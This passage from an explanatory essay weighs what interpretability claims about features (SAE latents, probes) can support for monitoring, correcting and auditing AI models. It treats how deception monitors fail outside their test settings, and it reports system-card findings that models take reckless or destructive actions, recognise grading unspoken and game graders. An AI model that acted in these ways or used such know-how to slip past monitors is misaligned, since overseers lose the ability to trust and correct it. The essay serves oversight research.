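The remedy is to name the concept of feature before running the test. For example, the claim that layer 12 contains French in a linearly readable form is false if no linear decoder can extract it. Baker and colleagues note that such tests check for both information and format, so the layer may still contain the information in another form. A researcher can then test that new claim, but the original one is still false.

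The most serious objection is that people tend to drop the qualifiers. A researcher shows that a latent detects French and calls it a French feature, and readers assume that it controls whether the model writes French. Baker and colleagues describe the same habit in neuroscience, where a study may show only that neurons respond to some property of a stimulus, but the word "represent" suggests that later brain regions use the information.

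They also ran an informal poll at their 2024 conference poster, asking visitors at which level they think about representations and at which level they publish. Some visitors thought at a higher level than they published at, and none did the reverse. This suggests that people are careful about what they claim in print but often think in terms that go beyond their evidence, which makes it easy to slip from "detects" to "controls".

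### What a tested link looks like

Pluralists can answer this objection by requiring evidence for every generalisation that links one concept to another, such as "latents that detect a topic usually steer the output towards it". To test this example, researchers should measure detection and steering separately, on latents that weren't used to form the generalisation, and include a comparison group of latents that don't detect the topic.

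In an invented example, 80 of 100 topic detectors steer well, compared with 20 of 100 other latents. For single words, 15 of 100 detectors steer well, compared with 12 of 100 other latents. Detection then predicts steering for topics but hardly at all for words. Jørgensen and Hansen's results with forum tags suggest that detection may really predict steering for topics.

A link also has to specify the edit. If researchers have tested a link only with small edits, it doesn't justify predictions about large ones. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, even predictions from gradients were often very inaccurate for large edits.

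Even if most latents that pass one test also pass a second, and most that pass the second also pass a third, it doesn't follow that most that pass the first pass the third. Suppose there are ten French detectors, of which the network uses nine, and that it uses 90 latents in all, of which 81 steer well. Both rates are 90%, and multiplying them would give 81% of French detectors steering well. However, the nine used latents that don't steer well could be the nine French detectors the network uses, in which case at most one of the ten detectors steers well. Researchers who want to use detectors for control therefore have to test directly whether they steer well, on the kind of latent they care about.

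A link is more trustworthy if its mechanism is known. If a researcher can trace how later components read the French latent and raise the probability of French words, they can predict where the link will fail. For example, if those components read the latent only when the prompt asks for a translation, adding the latent's direction to an ordinary English prompt should have little effect.

If links of this kind proved strong for most features and networks, researchers could merge some of the separate concepts, as the chemists merged three of their systems.

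## What oversight of AI systems needs from claims about features

People who oversee AI systems can usually say what they want to use a feature for, and the claims they need about the feature depend on that use. They may want to monitor a model for bad behaviour, correct that behaviour, find problems nobody has thought of, or assure others that a particular problem is absent.

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
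|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The unit fires whenever the behaviour occurs in deployment, and seldom otherwise | Description test on inputs like those in deployment |
| Correction | Changing the unit alters the behaviour and little else | Control test that also measures side effects |
| Discovery | The dictionary brings up problems that nobody named | Description test of each find, then a direct check of the problem itself |
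| Assurance | The network has no feature for the behaviour | Evidence that the search would have found the feature if it existed |

A good reconstruction score doesn't establish any of these claims. The score matters most for discovery and assurance, because a dictionary can't be used to find anything in the part of the activation it leaves out.

### Monitoring rare behaviour

In an invented example, a company monitors a chatbot with a unit that fires in 95% of bad exchanges (its recall, or sensitivity) and in 1% of good ones. One exchange in 10,000 is bad. A million exchanges then give these results:

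| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad exchanges | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good exchanges | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of exchanges that are bad, the precision is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

On a test set in which half the exchanges are bad, 99% of the same unit's alarms would be correct. That figure depends on the proportion of bad exchanges in the test set as much as on the unit, so reporting it alone is not enough to describe the unit.

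Raising the monitor's recall to 100% would catch the last five bad exchanges, but 99% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be correct. Checking the original alarms with a slower classifier can have a similar effect. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain.

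Successful steering would not change any number in the table. The table counts how often the unit fires on exchanges as they happen, while steering shows what the model does after someone has changed its activations. A unit that steers the model perfectly could still miss 40 of the 100 bad exchanges, so the company has to measure recall directly.

Ablation is more informative. Setting a silent latent to zero changes nothing, so if zeroing a latent stops the behaviour in 95 of 100 bad exchanges, the latent must have been active in at least those 95. Its recall on the exchanges tested is therefore at least 95%, but this test doesn't measure how often the latent is active when the behaviour is absent.

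### The "strategic deception" latent

A monitor can also pass its tests and then fail on new cases. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical SAE trained on a language model's activations as the model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. One latent fires on strategic deception, although the model has no feature for it. The model's deceptive moves come from a broader "power dynamics" feature and happen to cluster in one direction in these games.

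An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for power dynamics, war games and business deals. A deceptive move in a game activates power dynamics and war games, each at strength 1, and an honest move activates only war games. The latent points halfway between the directions for power dynamics and war games.

| Situation | Active directions | Reading along the latent |
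|---|---|---|
| Deceptive move in a game | power dynamics, war games | 1.41 |
| Honest move in a game | war games | 0.71 |
| Deception in a business deal | power dynamics, business deals | 0.71 |

An alarm threshold of 1 perfectly separates deceptive from honest moves when the researcher tests only on games. The monitor misses deception in a business deal because that deception produces the same reading as an honest move in a game.

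The latent could also pass a control test. Adding twice its direction adds 1.41 of power dynamics, which may well make the model deceive someone. The latent would then have a sensible label, perfect detection and successful steering, but a monitor built on it would still fail outside the games.

A monitor based on a power-dynamics feature would catch both kinds of deception. It would probably also flag honest bargaining and essays about politics, so the company would need to combine that feature with others. Knowing what the model computes would help the company choose a better monitor, but the company would still need to measure the monitor's errors.

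To get evidence that a feature belongs to the model and not just to the dataset, the post proposes a challenge. Someone is given five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to pick out the real ones without the dataset. This can be done from the weights in small networks that store features in superposition. In a large model, the most direct precaution is to test the monitor in settings that weren't used to find the latent.

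### Probes and SAEs in practice

SAEs seemed promising for monitoring because a classifier that uses only a few interpretable latents might ignore accidental patterns in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested this idea on prompts from users with harmful intentions. They used new jailbreaks to test how well each method generalized, and SAEs did worse than linear probes. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the study, reports that linear probes were nearly perfect, while many latents that seemed interpretable often failed to fire when they should. The team deprioritized basic SAE research partly because of these results.

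A larger comparison covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) report in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform those trained on the original activations, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. They point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same comparison, also warns that a better reconstruction score may not mean better results on tasks people care about.

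Google DeepMind now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the experiments that informed this deployment. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
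| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations with several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |

Running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model. In a combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, this system made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars are wide.

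If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 91 true alarms and 7,000 false ones per million prompts, based on its figures for short prompts. When Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's alarm threshold, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. At this invented attack rate, the weighting would still treat one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms, because ordinary prompts would outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one.

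The experiments also show why monitors need testing on realistic inputs. A simple linear probe that averages its readings over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts but 99.13% in very long ones. Both probes were trained only on short prompts, but the selected probe uses the highest reading from any short stretch of text, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the signal.

In the newest large study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that scores every token as the model reads and writes. They divided records of AI agents at work into chunks, such as a request or an action, and trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set and raised an alarm in 5.44% of the harmless records. A text monitor based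 on the language model Kimi K3, set to the same target for false alarms, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks.

These two percentages can't go directly into the formula for precision, because one counts chunks and the other counts whole records. About 45% of the test records also contained something harmful, far more than one would expect in ordinary use. The probe raised an alarm in only 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. So the false alarm rate varied about tenfold with the kind of work, even at the same threshold.

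The labels came from a language model's answers to a series of questions about each chunk. Chunks without a clear verdict got no label, and the evaluation excluded them. The 93.1% therefore applies only to chunks that got a label, and recall might be lower on borderline cases.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being detected by the probe fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. They have integrated the probe into software for serving language models, where it reduced output by 0.6% when it ran on its own graphics processor.

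All of these results come from description tests, which are the right kind of evidence for a monitor. But Kramár and colleagues look for harmful requests, and Alfano and colleagues for user-directed misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, notes that Anthropic's comparable probes also focus on misuse. Experts can label a request for malware by reading it, but the moments when a model intends to deceive someone are harder to label. There is therefore less basis for measuring recall on such behaviour.

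### Correction and its side effects

To correct a behaviour, an overseer needs to know whether an edit works and what else it changes. Side effects matter more when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose an edit prevents 90% of bad exchanges but spoils 0.5% of good ones. If the company applies it to all million exchanges in the invented example, 100 of which are bad, it prevents 90 bad answers and spoils about 5,000 good ones.

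The company could instead apply the edit only when the monitor flags an exchange. The edit would then prevent about 86 bad answers and spoil about 50 good ones, if it works as well on flagged exchanges as on others. A monitor that is useless for banning users might be good enough to trigger a mild edit. The monitor and the edit could use different units, as long as the company tests the combination.

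Correction also requires more precise knowledge of the network than classification does. Joshi and colleagues suggest the minimum knowledge needed for three tasks. Classification requires knowing the activations only up to a transformation that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering may require finding the right subspace for a concept, but not the individual directions in it. Editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements, because otherwise the edit may change something else. Joshi and colleagues pose as an open question whether these minimums are sufficient in practice.

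### Discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. In a detection or steering task, someone chooses a concept in advance, such as dogs or flattery, and researchers can then look for it with many methods. In a discovery task, the goal is to find the concept, so the researcher searches an SAE's long list of candidates for those that meet some criterion.

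To study what makes people click on news headlines, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

Other researchers examined the activations of a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this.

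A third study, closer to oversight, used SAEs to find which properties of a model's answers predict people's preferences in data used to train chatbots. Its findings included a preference for toxic answers and a dislike of answers that emphasise environmental sustainability. Someone who tested only for expected faults might have missed the dislike of sustainability answers.

Researchers can use unreliable latents for discovery because they can check the result without them. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label headlines for protests directly and count the clicks. This check works even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines, but when a latent is used as a monitor, every case it misses goes undetected.

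This explains well why SAEs can be useful despite poor results on other tasks. It doesn't show that they are always the best tool for discovery, and simple methods sometimes find spurious patterns just as well. Peng, Movva and colleagues also acknowledge results, including those of Arad and colleagues, in which SAEs do well on known concepts, so the division between discovery and work on known concepts isn't strict. And for some overseers, the most important problems are known ones, such as deception.

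The checks in these studies also catch only false discoveries. If the SAE has no latent for a problem, the checks won't reveal it. Ten genuine discoveries show that the method can find problems, but not how many it missed.

### Assurance needs completeness

To claim that a network has *no* feature for deception, it isn't enough to search a dictionary and find none. The search must also have been likely to succeed. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the network has such a feature, and that a dictionary would contain it with probability *c* if it exists. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is

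$$\frac{0.2\,(1-c)}{0.2\,(1-c) + 0.8}$$

If *c* is 95%, the chance falls from 20% to 1.2%. If *c* is 9%, it falls only to 18.5%.

The second figure is based on an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The share may be quite different in a real language model, and it is probably lower for rare features.

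A description test of the network's behaviour can miss a rare fault. A fault that appears in one session out of 10,000 would be absent from a sample of 3,217 sessions about 72% of the time. If the unit for that fault never fires in the data used to train the SAE, training won't push the SAE to learn that unit.

Researchers can estimate *c* by planting faults in copies of a model and counting how many an independent team finds. The estimate depends on the planted faults resembling those that arise on their own. A network could also behave deceptively without any single feature for deception, just as a chess program can prefer a move without a variable that represents the reason. In that case, even a complete list of features would not settle whether the network is deceptive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds it unclear whether the field's current methods are sufficient for the crucial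 failures that behavioural tests don't handle well.

### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The card's interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. This claim is about what is happening inside the model as it acts, so it depends on a description test. The claim doesn't establish that the awareness causes the actions or that removing it would stop them.

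The same card covers cases in which a model recognises that someone is grading it but doesn't write this down. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card, puts this at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. In 6%, the awareness was actively exploitative. It affected how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge, but not the code itself.

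These figures also rely on description tests, and their accuracy depends on the tool's error rates. If a tool caught half the cases and raised false alarms in 2% of the others, a reading of 24% would mean a true rate of about 46%. If it caught 90% of the cases and raised false alarms in 10% of the others, the same reading would mean a true rate of about 18%. These error rates are invented, but they show why such a percentage should be reported with the tool's measured recall and false alarm rate.

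Anthropic used SAEs more directly for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's card, researchers trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers used gradients to pick out the causally important latents. Gradients predict the effect of a small edit, but they don't replace a control test. *Section 4b* of the notes describes an automated system that sampled records from training and used latents associated with deception, gaming the grader and awareness of being tested. Monitoring of this kind needs a description test as evidence.

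Anthropic has also used control tests. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has separate sections on reading the model's internal awareness of being tested and on suppressing it. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes the same two steps for Mythos: detecting the unspoken awareness, then suppressing it to see whether the model behaves differently.

If a model behaves worse once researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, its good behaviour in tests probably depended partly on that awareness, though damage from the edit could also explain the change. If its behaviour stays the same, that is reassuring only with evidence that the edit removed the awareness completely, because the model might store the same information elsewhere.

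Evidence about features has not replaced evidence from behaviour. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents that people had observed in the models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

### Whether claims match their evidence

An overseer who relies on published research needs to know how far its wording goes beyond what its methods can support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models. They sorted both methods and wording into three levels: correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They put words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" at the third level because these imply a specific or unique mechanism.

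Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had stronger wording than the method supports. Most of these were one level too strong, but 12.4% of all scorable claims were two levels too strong, as when researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something. Overstatement was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

The exact figure is not very reliable. A language model did most of the annotation, and people arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. The share falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases like "the circuit" are accepted as harmless, and it was 41.9% when the same language model classified the claims from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues' own checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim that X and Y are associated, although the annotators put "encodes" at the highest level. Joshi and colleagues stress that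 strong wording doesn't make a finding wrong, and they single out Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini as a good example of claims that match the evidence.

A separate audit, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, patching supports a claim about the normal mechanism only if the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers in the first sample had a section on such assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, where they should have stated an assumption.

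Two people checked a second sample of 30 papers and also found no section on assumptions. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers made the same substitution, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. But they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where a section on assumptions wouldn't normally appear, so not finding one is weak evidence that the papers lack it. The first sample is better evidence on this point, though it is small and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately.

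Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. Joshi and colleagues propose a seven-item reporting checklist that covers the quantity measured, the level of the method, the level of the claim, whether those levels match, the alternatives that remain, the variations tested, and the range of cases to which the result applies.

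For the latent found in Civilization and Risk, a researcher following these rules might write: "This latent fires on deceptive moves in two games. We have not tested other settings or ruled out that it detects power struggles in war games." Those findings are too narrow to justify building a general deception monitor, but describing them as "we found the model's strategic deception feature" could encourage people to build one.

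*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grading claims and includes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives evidence for each item on a list. Such a tool can find omissions quickly, but authors could pass its check with standard phrases. Lin and Liu anticipate this and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones.

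### Does oversight need one concept of feature?

Monitoring and correction don't seem to require settling whether something is a feature. A company can measure a monitor's recall and false alarms without deciding whether the monitor reads a feature. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built can combine readings from several layers, transforms them non-linearly and keeps a memory of earlier tokens, so it is not a direction and doesn't resemble any of the usual candidate units. The company can also judge an edit by its effects. In discovery, researchers can check each problem directly once they have a name for it.

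The case for settling the question is that measurements cover only the situations that someone tested, and overseers worry about new ones. If the deception monitor reads the same variable that the model uses to deceive people, overseers have a reason to expect the monitor to work in business deals as well as in games. On the view that a feature is a variable in the model's computation, researchers should look for that variable. Pluralists can accept this advice, since they also recognise features that the network uses, but they would want tests showing that detecting the variable catches the behaviour.

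Assurance that a model lacks a feature depends heavily on how "feature" is defined. The claim "no deception feature is present" has no clear meaning until someone says what would count as one. Korznikov and colleagues could calculate that SAEs found 9% of the features only because they had put the features into the data themselves. In a real model, nobody can calculate the share a dictionary has found without first deciding what counts as a feature.

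An overseer searching a model for a feature needs to define what the search is meant to rule out, but does not need one definition of "feature" for every purpose. For example, the overseer could try to show that no direction in a certain layer both carries information about a planned deception and affects the model's answer. That claim is precise enough to test, even if a paper about steering uses "feature" in a different sense. If all the tests for features turned out to measure the same property, overseers would save a great deal of work, because evidence for one use would count towards the others. Until researchers show that, a team that has validated a latent for monitoring has to run new tests before using it for correction.
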